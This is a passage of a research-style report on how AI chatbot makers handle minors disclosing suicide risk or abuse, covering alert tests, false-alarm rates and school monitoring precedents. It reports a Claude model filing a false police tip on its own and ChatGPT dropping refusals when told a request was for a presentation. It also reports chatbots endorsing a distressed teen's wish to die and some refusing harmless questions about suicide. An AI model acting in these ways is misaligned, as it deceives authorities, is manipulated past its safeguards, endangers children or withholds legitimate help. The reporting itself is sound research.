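| Meta (Meta AI) | Teens can use the assistant; Meta paused their access to its AI characters in January 2026 | Alerts about self-harm in AI chats, announced as planned in February 2026 | Contractors have read some chats to improve the product | Contacts emergency services over some social media posts; unclear for AI chats |
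| Snap (My AI) | Ages 13 and over | No known alerts, but parents have been able to switch off its replies since 2024 | Safety staff handle reports from users | May notify emergency services about a user in distress |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Adults only | Nothing | Staff check accounts that may belong to minors | No known public criterion; reported a user over alleged threats in August 2026 |

None of the other five companies appears to have published a route to child protection services either. At most, they offer a crisis referral, which leaves the child to make the call.

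Keeping minors out reduces the number of disclosures a company receives, but it makes the remaining ones awkward to handle. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its software flags users who say in chat that they are under 18, and that the company closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. Claude also shows crisis resources when software detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. A 14-year-old who mentions both her age and her suicidal thoughts could receive a helpline number and then lose her account. Anthropic has no linked parent to alert, and a child who loses her account after revealing her age will probably lie about it next time.

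Character.AI's change went further, because it had many teenage users used to talking to its characters. The company replaced open-ended chat with structured features such as interactive stories. A child can still disclose something in a story, but she no longer has a character who answers as a friend would. The weekly summary for parents would not show a disclosure, because it leaves out what the child wrote.

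Google and Snap rely more on parents deciding in advance whether a child can use the chatbot. A parent can refuse a young child access to Gemini or switch off My AI, but neither option helps a parent who has allowed the chatbot and doesn't know that the child has become suicidal. Meta's planned alerts would be more like OpenAI's.

Meta and Snap have long experience with emergencies. Since 2017, Facebook has used software to find posts that suggest a risk of suicide, and its reviewers have asked local responders to check on thousands of people. This is much closer to what crisis lines do than OpenAI's policy is. Private conversations with a chatbot may deserve more protection than posts that friends can read, but Facebook's practice shows that a technology company can organize calls to local responders.

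### The 14-year-old tells ChatGPT

Suppose the girl gave her real age when she signed up, and no parent has linked an account. ChatGPT would probably respond sympathetically to all three disclosures and give her a crisis line number. OpenAI would have no parent to alert about her suicidal thoughts, and its stated practice offers no clear alternative unless Altman's rule of September 2025 is in force and harm is imminent. OpenAI would tell no one about her father's violence. Her wish to hurt a classmate probably wouldn't count as an imminent and credible risk without, for example, a plan to do it the next morning.

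If her mother has linked an account, the girl's suicidal thoughts could trigger an alert to her mother, who could then stay with her. But an alert limited to what the mother needs to know about self-harm might leave out what the girl said about her father, and the mother's first reaction may be to tell him. The reviewer who approved the alert may have read both disclosures in the same conversation. A school counselor who had heard both could speak to the mother alone and would have to report the father. OpenAI's April account does not explain whether a reviewer may delay an alert or add a warning when a parent seems to be the danger.

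If she kept bringing up the classmate, ChatGPT might end the chat, and OpenAI might later pause or close her account. OpenAI would tell her mother about a closure over violent threats, but it would not contact the classmate's mother. The school would find out only if the police or the girl's family told it.

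## How reliably do chatbots and their alerts respond to a minor in danger?

Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, published in October 2026, is one of the few outside tests of how ChatGPT and its alerts respond to a child in danger. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched in August and half afterwards. They rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep teens off it until it is safer. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting, but it was much less reliable at getting a child in danger to someone who could help.

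### Accounts that sent no alerts

To test parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each one to a parent account before sending any messages. They played four characters: a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father, a 13-year-old who self-harms, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two characters, and all included explicit disclosures within the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but no parent account ever received one.

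OpenAI objected that newly linked accounts need time to activate, and told Common Sense Media that alerts start working about three hours after linking. It then added this to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several of the older links "still provided no notifications."

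The tests on newer links provide little evidence about how alerts work once they are active. The tests on older links count against OpenAI, but there were only "several" such links. Suppose there were five, and each conversation had the same chance of triggering an alert. A system that caught 45% of such conversations would miss all five about one time in twenty. The test therefore can't show that alerts never work on new accounts, but it does suggest that parents shouldn't rely on them, since even a system that caught 45% of explicit disclosures would miss more than half.

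None of the four characters threatened anyone else, so the test did not cover OpenAI's alerts about violence. A teenager can also unlink her account from her parent's at any time.

### What triggers an alert

Alerts did arrive during longer tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of these warranted crisis resources, such as a hotline number. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another 13-year-old's account, of which 251 warranted crisis resources. The parent account again received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic.

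An alert is about a child rather than a single message, so two alerts for 541 prompts does not mean that the system missed 539 emergencies. But neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more as the testers kept writing about the same dangers. A parent who received one undated alert and then heard nothing might reasonably assume that the crisis had passed.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. That is plausible, but the accounts differed in other ways. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, had sent far more messages about crises, and had probably been linked for much longer, while those that produced none were new and free. OpenAI also did not switch on eating-disorder alerts until September 10, so no earlier conversation about eating could have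 triggered one. The later self-harm alert came from a test on August 28, three days after that round of testing began. If the account was new at the start of the round, a few days of history were enough to trigger an alert.

A better test would send the same messages from old and new accounts that had all been linked for at least a day. It should also include a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and suddenly discloses that she is suicidal. Common Sense Media suspects that she would be no better protected than someone with a new account, but it inferred this from accounts with either no history or a history full of crises.

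In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were on. A therapist would have explained the exceptions to confidentiality at the start. A child who learns about them only when her mother receives an alert has good reason not to confide in ChatGPT again.

### Missed crisis referrals

The testers also measured ChatGPT's replies by sending the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch, from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201.

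| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the child to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the child to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

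ChatGPT for Teens gave no referral in about one in four of the cases that warranted one. Most of its replies in those cases still told the child to talk to a trusted adult, which did not count as a resource. For a suicidal child with caring parents, that may be better advice than a phone number she won't call.

The results varied by topic. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both rounds, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. On depression, that share fell from 63% to 3%. No reply about eating disorders named a hotline in either round, although most offered some other resource. ChatGPT's hotline referrals for substance use rose from 4% to 58%. But it also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted them. A teenager who often sees a hotline number for no reason may learn to ignore it.

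Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the child was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Yet one prompt described a friend who had hurt herself, said goodbye and stopped answering, and a crisis counselor would want to know where she was.

OpenAI disputes the decline in hotline referrals, saying its larger-scale data shows more hotline resources appearing for under-18s over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true. Common Sense Media measured how often a hotline appeared when psychiatrists thought the prompt warranted a crisis resource. Even if that rate fell, the total number of hotlines shown could rise because more children were writing about crises, or because ChatGPT was offering hotlines to children who didn't need them.

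OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of the before-and-after comparison, so the decline may be unrelated to the teen version. The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six replies, though the fall of about 20 in replies with hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its raters agreed, so it is unclear whether other psychiatrists would have chosen the same 201 prompts.

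Funding is another possible source of bias. Common Sense Media lists the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic among the funders of the institute that ran the tests, and says that the institute alone controls its results. In January, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced their support for a joint California ballot measure on children's safety with AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). The ties to OpenAI would be more likely to soften the verdict than to make it harsher, although Anthropic, which also funds the institute, competes with OpenAI.

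### Apps that phone a parent

Some smaller services respond much faster. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), testers simulated crises in Alongside and Sonar, two apps that schools provide to students. In both, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. In the most serious simulation, the response included starting a mandated report.

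The apps did better because they had people ready to act, not because their software was better. Alongside's system labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None," which a school counselor checking the dashboard might have overlooked. Sonar has a trained person in every conversation with a student, though a coach who approves AI-suggested replies all day may eventually stop reading them carefully.

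These apps also have a much easier job than OpenAI. Alongside serves more than 100,000 students and Sonar more than 25,000, and a school already knows each student's name and whom to call. OpenAI has over a billion users and often doesn't know a user's name or whom to call. But the apps also notified the school, so someone outside the family knew. If the guardian is hurting the child, telling someone outside the family could matter more than calling quickly.

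### Peer-reviewed tests

Academic studies have tested more chatbots, usually with far fewer conversations for each. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher used set prompts to play three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who used drugs or alcohol. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was involved.

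The general assistants did far better than the companion chatbots. They recognized that the teenager needed more help in 27 of 30 conversations and named a specific resource in 22. The companion chatbots recognized the need in 18 of 45 conversations and named a resource in only 5. The pediatricians rated 83% of the general assistants' responses as appropriate, compared with 22% of the companion chatbots'. The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, but each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, so the study provides little evidence of whether any particular chatbot would respond the same way twice.

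*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Most studies test chatbots with a single message written by a researcher, and none of those reviewed examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. The newest models score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks, so these benchmarks do little to distinguish between them. The review found almost no research on how well chatbots in public use detect suicide risk as a conversation unfolds. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers a human alternative to chatbots, but the gaps they describe are real.

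A crisis referral may not be a good measure of success. None of the adults interviewed about using chatbots during a crisis reported calling a crisis line, even though chatbots had referred them to one. The review found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. A reply could therefore get the top score in these tests and still leave the child without help.

The limited evidence from real teenagers is worrying but hard to interpret. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody can check what those chatbots wrote, and the figure covers many products besides ChatGPT.

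### Little evidence on abuse

Researchers have studied how chatbots respond to disclosures of abuse much less than how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The most direct test is the sexual assault scenario in Brewster and colleagues' study, which covers only 25 conversations. Chatbots scored about as well on it as on the other two scenarios, but some replies were harmful. According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, one chatbot told the teenager, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention," which blames the victim.

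The suicidal 14-year-old in Common Sense Media's test had an abusive father, but the test was designed to measure alerts about suicide. Results from other prompts were somewhat encouraging. When testers described a risk from someone else, such as an aggressive brother or a stranger online, ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult and often listed several options. But the trusted adult may well be a parent when the risk is a brother, so these results give little evidence of how ChatGPT responds to abuse by parents.

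These tests also don't show whether a chatbot would notice abuse that a child only hints at, and OpenAI has no abuse alert that anyone could test.

### Why danger is hard to detect

Chatbots are now fairly good at recognizing explicit statements of suicidal intent, but children often don't make such statements. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy and companion chatbots with fictional teenagers in distress. All ten responded immediately to explicit mentions of suicide or violence. But when one of the teenagers, a depressed girl, wrote that she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity," three chatbots supported the idea.

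Statements that look harmless on their own can also signal danger when combined. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which a user mentioned a serious loss and then asked a factual question that, in that context, could suggest planning. Chatbots responded inappropriately to such prompts at least 20% of the time. Software that judges each message separately will miss the connection, and the problem is worse when a child spreads hints over several days.

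In November 2025, Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI covering 13 mental health conditions. The chatbots usually handled a single clear message well, but their performance fell sharply as conversations grew longer. They missed warning signs and got distracted by side issues, for instance by offering medical explanations for psychiatric emergencies. All four chatbots now run on newer models, so the results may no longer hold.

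If Common Sense Media is right that alerts depend on accumulated history, they may work better for a child who reveals danger gradually than for one who discloses it suddenly, though they need to work for both.

Chatbots may also be unable to tell whether a question is really for fiction or schoolwork. In *Fake friend*, a study that predates ChatGPT's teen version, researchers posed as a 13-year-old. When ChatGPT refused to answer, it often relented if they said the question was for a presentation or a friend. The study also sent prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers and rated 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. But some students really are preparing presentations on suicide, and stricter filters would block their questions too. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which many chatbots refused to answer even harmless questions about suicide, such as what the word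 means.

A counselor who is unsure what a child means can ask. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of questions about eating, weight and appearance, the chatbots usually gave a list of advice without asking for context. ChatGPT for Teens now asks fewer questions, which may make ambiguous messages harder to interpret.

Retractions are especially risky. One of Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget everything and tell no one. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. In Nicole Eisel's case, the Maryland court did not treat her denial as decisive. A teenager may retract a disclosure because she was joking or because she fears what will happen next. If the chatbot deletes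 the disclosure, it has less information to draw on when she hints at the same thing later.

Even a system that understood a child's words perfectly could not tell for certain whether the child was about to act. Trained counselors also struggle to predict this. The more realistic goal is to notice that something may be wrong and find out more.

### Children whom ChatGPT treats as adults

Common Sense Media also tested OpenAI's age prediction, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers playing young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, middle school homework and needing their parents to drive them places, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age back, but it never moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

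OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so seven days was too short to show that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI also says it gives users some extra content protections while it decides, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The testers saw no change. Even if OpenAI's account is right, a child who signs up as an adult, including one who is suicidal, may go without full protection for up to two weeks.

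OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not acting on a single statement of age, since an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or ask a question on behalf of a child. But the company could treat a user as a child for the rest of a worrying conversation without reclassifying the whole account. If the user turned out to be an adult, she would have received more cautious replies than she needed.

Weak age checks predate ChatGPT for Teens and are also a problem at other companies. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's age checks in November 2025. Only nine of the 25 chatbots that Brewster and colleagues studied had any process for verifying age, and the study counted merely asking for a date of birth as such a process.

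## What do false alarms cost, and how many would there be?

Common Sense Media's tests mostly counted dangers that ChatGPT and its alerts missed. OpenAI could miss fewer by having its software raise an alarm on weaker evidence, but more of the alarms would then concern children in no danger. Serious danger is rare, so even very accurate software would raise many false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

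A detector's sensitivity is the share of children in danger whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of children not in danger whom it leaves alone. A parent who receives an alert cares more about its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. That depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the danger is among all the children the software watches:

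positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is correct alerts, and the part after it is all alerts, correct and false.

Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot in a week, 0.15% of them (15,000) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the software flags 90% of those. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the software's specificity.

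| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Teens with signs, flagged | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Teens with signs, missed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Other teens flagged | 99,850 | 9,985 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 57% |

At 99% specificity, the software wrongly flags one in every 100 teenagers without signs, but about seven of every eight alerts are wrong. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.985%.

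The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and covers users of all ages, so applying it to teenagers is an assumption. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially. It may also include false positives, since OpenAI had to detect these conversations to count them. The sensitivity and specificity in the example are invented, because OpenAI appears to have published neither for its parental alerts. The company does say that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, much as an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

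The example also counts an alarm as correct if the teenager had written about planning or intending suicide, but most of these 13,500 teenagers would probably not attempt it that week.

False alerts add up over time. At 99% specificity, about 41% of teenagers who never showed any signs would set off at least one false alert within a year if each week's errors fell at random. At 99.9%, about 5% would. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same children, such as a girl who writes horror stories. Fewer families would then get a false alert, but some would get many.

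### What human review changes

A reviewer who reads each flagged conversation would act as a second test. If reviewers kept 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, then at 99% specificity 12,825 correct flags and 9,985 false ones would remain, raising the share that are correct from 12% to 56%. Reviewers would also wrongly dismiss the flags for 675 teenagers, raising the number missed from 1,500 to 2,175. At ten minutes per conversation, the work would take about 470 full-time reviewers.

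Companies that monitor students' school accounts already combine software with human review. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) says its software analyzed nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year and people reviewed 8.7 million of them. The reviewers passed 482,203 incidents to school districts, or about 5.5% of what they reviewed, and considered 26,855 of those urgent enough for a phone call.

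Review on this scale can be hasty. *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal article on Gaggle, mentions critics' doubts about low-paid contract reviewers who are expected to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 200 an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds for each incident, which is enough time to recognize a book report but hardly enough to follow a conversation that has gone on for days.

Slower review has limits too, since the reviewer reads the same words as the software and may misread them in the same way. Experts can also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a child is in danger is a different task, but probably no easier. Review is most useful when the reviewer can see something that the software ignored, such as the homework assignment that prompted a violent story.

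### Schools have tried this

The nearest precedent for scanning children's chats is the software that thousands of American school districts use to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. An Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), found that one such program, Gaggle, alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 alerts about homework. Gaggle's human reviewers check alerts before sending them, so they had presumably approved these false alarms.

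One former student said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay, because it contained the words "mental health." The principal's office also summoned students from a photography class over suspected nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures, but some students had backups that showed the flags were mistaken. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that is right, Lawrence received some serious warnings along with roughly 800 alerts about nonissues.

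A false alarm that ends in a conversation with a counselor may do little harm. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, about one in ten of those enrolled. One was a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told reporters she was glad the school was being safe but thought it could be "a bit much." A counselor at another school in the district said even a false alarm let her meet a student she might not have met before.

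A false alarm can do far more harm once the police are involved. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message that Gaggle had flagged. Her friends had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers questioned and strip-searched her and did not let her parents talk to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

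The message read like a threat, so it was reasonable for the software to flag it. A threat assessment team could have talked to her and her friends and would probably have treated it as a transient threat. But a Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment." A chatbot company that makes referrals to the police would likewise have no control over what they do next.

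### Has monitoring saved lives?

Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25. According to Education Week (2021), the company reached an earlier one-year total of 1,408 by counting cases based on reports from school districts, flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. A student could therefore be counted as saved without anyone knowing what she would have done if nobody had intervened.

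The best statistical evidence concerns a competing product, GoGuardian Beacon. The preprint *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 counties where schools used Beacon steadily with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The gap remained after adjustments for demographics and region.

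That is a large difference, and even an effect a quarter that size would justify many false alarms. But the counties were not chosen at random, and a district that buys suicide-prevention software may also be hiring counselors. Causal inferences are limited, according to the preprint. GoGuardian (2025), which sells Beacon, writes "We analyzed" when describing the analysis on its website, so the research may not be independent of the company.

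Local success stories are weaker evidence. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the Neosho district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and has had none since. GoGuardian credits its own efforts for the change. Even if the average stayed at two, a year without a suicide would happen by chance about one time in seven. Districts are also most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad year, when the number would probably have fallen anyway.

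No independent study has shown that monitoring measurably reduces student suicide or violence, according to Newsday. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 RAND report on these tools, told the paper that without enough counselors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention." Time noted that no study had followed up flagged students to find out how many had been at risk, or looked for at-risk students whom the software had missed. Without such studies, nobody can calculate what share of at-risk students the software flags (its sensitivity) or what share of flagged students are at risk (its positive predictive value). Lawrence's records show only how many alerts school officials took seriously.

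Some of these questions may come up in court. Nine current and former Lawrence students sued their district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product and that a jury trial is due in January 2027.

### What over-reporting does in child protection

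Child protection agencies have far more experience with reports that lead nowhere. They received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post about the federal report of the same name. CWLA's lower total of about 4.09 million apparently doesn't include an estimate for states that don't count rejected calls. Agencies accepted 47.1% of the referrals, and 2,058,720 reports led to an investigation or an "alternative response," in which the agency offers help without deciding whether abuse happened.

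The agencies found that 15.8% of the children involved in those responses were victims. They found the allegations unsubstantiated for 56.2% and gave 13.9% an alternative response. Another 11.8% were not the subject of any allegation, and many of these were probably siblings of a child who was.

Some of the five in six reports that are not substantiated may still be true, because a frightened child denied everything or was too young to explain. The blog Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a report to a hotline predicted later maltreatment reports almost as well as a substantiated one did. States also apply different standards. Maine confirms 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, but children in Maine are unlikely to suffer 13 times as much abuse. The blog opposes the current movement to scale back child protection, but its caution about these figures seems right.

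Pennsylvania expanded its reporting law after the conviction of Jerry Sandusky, a university football coach who had abused boys for years while officials kept quiet. The state extended the duty to report to almost every adult who works or volunteers with children, broadened the definition of abuse and raised the penalties for failing to report. ProPublica and NBC News found that in the five years after the changes took effect in 2015, nearly 200,000 children were reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect, 72% more than in the five years before. Agencies dismissed roughly nine in ten of the allegations as unfounded.

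The agencies identified about 6,000 more children who might have been harmed and might otherwise have gone unnoticed, or about one in 14 of the roughly 84,000 additional children reported. Sexual abuse was the reason for the reforms, but the extra reporting did not increase the number of confirmed victims, which was 10,410 before the reforms and 10,399 after. Over the same period, the number of children in sexual abuse investigations rose from 29,766 to 42,366.

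News-Aegis' *Questions remain about effectiveness of legal reforms following Sandusky sexual abuse scandal* found a similar pattern over a shorter period. Between 2010 and 2015, reports in Pennsylvania rose from 24,615 to 40,590, while the share that agencies substantiated fell from one in seven to one in ten. The strongest cases tend to reach an agency even under a narrow rule, so a wider rule mostly adds weaker ones. Each time a company loosened its threshold for chatbot alerts, the added alerts would probably be less accurate than those it already sent.

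Pennsylvania spent only 6% more on abuse investigations over those years. In 2015, caseworkers failed to answer 41,990 calls to the state's hotline, 22% of the total, according to a state audit described in Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017). Some of those callers may have been trying to report a child in serious danger. A former hotline worker told ProPublica that many professionals admitted they were calling only because of the tougher penalties. A company worried about lawsuits could easily start reporting just to protect itself.

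Todd Stephens, a state legislator who helped write the reforms, cites the 6,000 additional children as evidence that they worked. Jon Rubin, a state child welfare official, also defended the reforms, asking whether preventing unnecessary reports would be worth even one more child hurt or killed. His question is fair, but it leaves out the possibility that extra reports could put other children at risk. Rachel Berger, a pediatrician who served on the task force that preceded the reforms, told legislators in 2020 that the changes may have made children less safe by straining the system.

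Research comparing states gives weaker evidence against universal reporting duties than critics suggest. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used data on 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013 to compare states where every adult must report with states where only certain people must. Rates of total and confirmed reports did not differ, but an individual report was less likely to be confirmed in the universal states, especially if it came from a nonprofessional. ProPublica summarizes the study as showing that universal duties led to more unfounded reports, which goes further than the finding on total rates. A comparison of states in a single year also cannot show what happens when a state changes its law.

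The result for nonprofessionals is the most relevant to a chatbot company. A content moderator who reads one conversation has less evidence than a teacher who sees the child every day, so the moderator's reports may be confirmed less often.

### Whose families get investigated

False reports don't affect all racial groups equally. Black children made up about 42% of Philadelphia's child population but about 66% of reports to the city's child welfare agency, according to a 2020 report that ProPublica cites. Researchers estimate that more than half of Black children in the United States will be the subject of an investigation by age 18, nearly double the rate for white children.

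Some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger, for instance because poverty puts families under strain. The National Criminal Justice Training Center's *National Child Abuse Prevention Month* (2026) gives 2024 rates of confirmed maltreatment of 11.8 per 1,000 for Black children and 13.3 for American Indian and Alaska Native children, compared with 7.2 for all children. But confirmed cases come from the families that people report, so bias in reporting affects these rates too. Raz writes in *Preventing Child Abuse* that clinicians overreport abuse among minority and low-income families and underreport it among white and more privileged ones.

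Poverty can look like neglect. Every state's definition of maltreatment includes at least one factor related to income, according to Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024). Even in states that required reporters to be trained, reports of neglect alone were less likely to be substantiated than reports of other maltreatment.

A chatbot cannot see a child's skin color or worn-out shoes, which might reduce bias in reporting. But a child may well tell it that there is no food in the house or that her family sleeps in a car. Software that flags such messages as neglect would mostly find poor families, and many of them need money or a food bank more than an investigation.

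An investigation burdens a family even when it clears the parents. Raz notes that children are questioned, physically examined and occasionally removed from home temporarily. Parents may also become afraid to ask for help. April Lee, a Black mother in Philadelphia, told ProPublica that she had confided in a doctor after being raped and believed that someone at the clinic had then reported her. The agency took her three children, and it took her about five years to regain custody of them all.

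### When technology companies report the wrong person

The best-known false alarm by a technology company involved a father in San Francisco. In February 2021 he photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and cleared him by the end of 2021, but Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in August 2022. He lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs.

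Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. The father could have explained the pictures in a minute if Google had asked before reporting him, but asking a real abuser would give him a chance to destroy evidence. Pictures like these are also easier to judge than most disclosures, because a reviewer only has to decide what they show, whereas assessing a threat requires guessing what the writer will do.

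A company can also report a teenager's joke to law enforcement. Shahar Pasch, a Florida lawyer, told Lurye about a client who had joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. The app's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours.

It is less certain that Anthropic's report to San Francisco police was a false alarm. The user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights," according to the Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post. He later said he had been joking, but he might have said the same if he had been serious. A therapist who heard him say this about a named person would have had good reason to call the police.

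How Anthropic made the report is easier to criticize. Common Dreams reports that the company told police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them transcripts of the chats, so they could not judge for themselves how serious he had been. (Common Dreams dates the call to the previous year, Al Jazeera to August 2026.) A company that reports a child could make the same mistake by sending only its own conclusion. Sending the whole conversation would reveal more of what the child confided, but it would help police recognize a joke.

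In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic discovered this only about two months later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable," as Fortune reported in October. This was not a detection error, because no user had disclosed anything, and the tip ended up as spam. But the incident is a good argument against letting a chatbot file reports on its own. A model that can invent a tip about a murder could invent one about a child's father, and an agency that receives many false tips may start ignoring real ones.

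### When the police come to the door

An alert that arrives at night often leads to a welfare check, in which police officers visit a home to see whether someone is safe. The Pitch reports that districts using GoGuardian Beacon often rely on local police to check on students after hours. Most visits probably end peacefully, and a few surely save a life. But they bring armed officers to a child who may be frightened, angry or unable to follow orders. In September 2020, police in Salt Lake City shot and seriously wounded Linden Cameron, a 13-year-old autistic boy, after his mother called 911 for help with a mental health crisis. The boy did need help, so the call was not a false alarm, but the police response put him in danger.

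Officers who expect a weapon are more likely to draw their own. In November 2026, students sued Baltimore County's schools over an AI system that had mistaken a bag of chips for a gun. Police had drawn their guns on teenagers at the school, according to Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*. The students allege that the schools had no protocols to protect students against false alerts. The system analyzed video rather than text, but a report that a teenager has written about shooting people would lead officers to expect a weapon in much the same way.

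Visits can also end in hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed emergency care. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children who undergo an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic and damaging.

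No one appears to have counted how often alerts from monitoring software lead to police visits, or studied what happens to the children afterwards, so the balance of benefit and harm is as uncertain as it is for active rescue.

### What children stop saying

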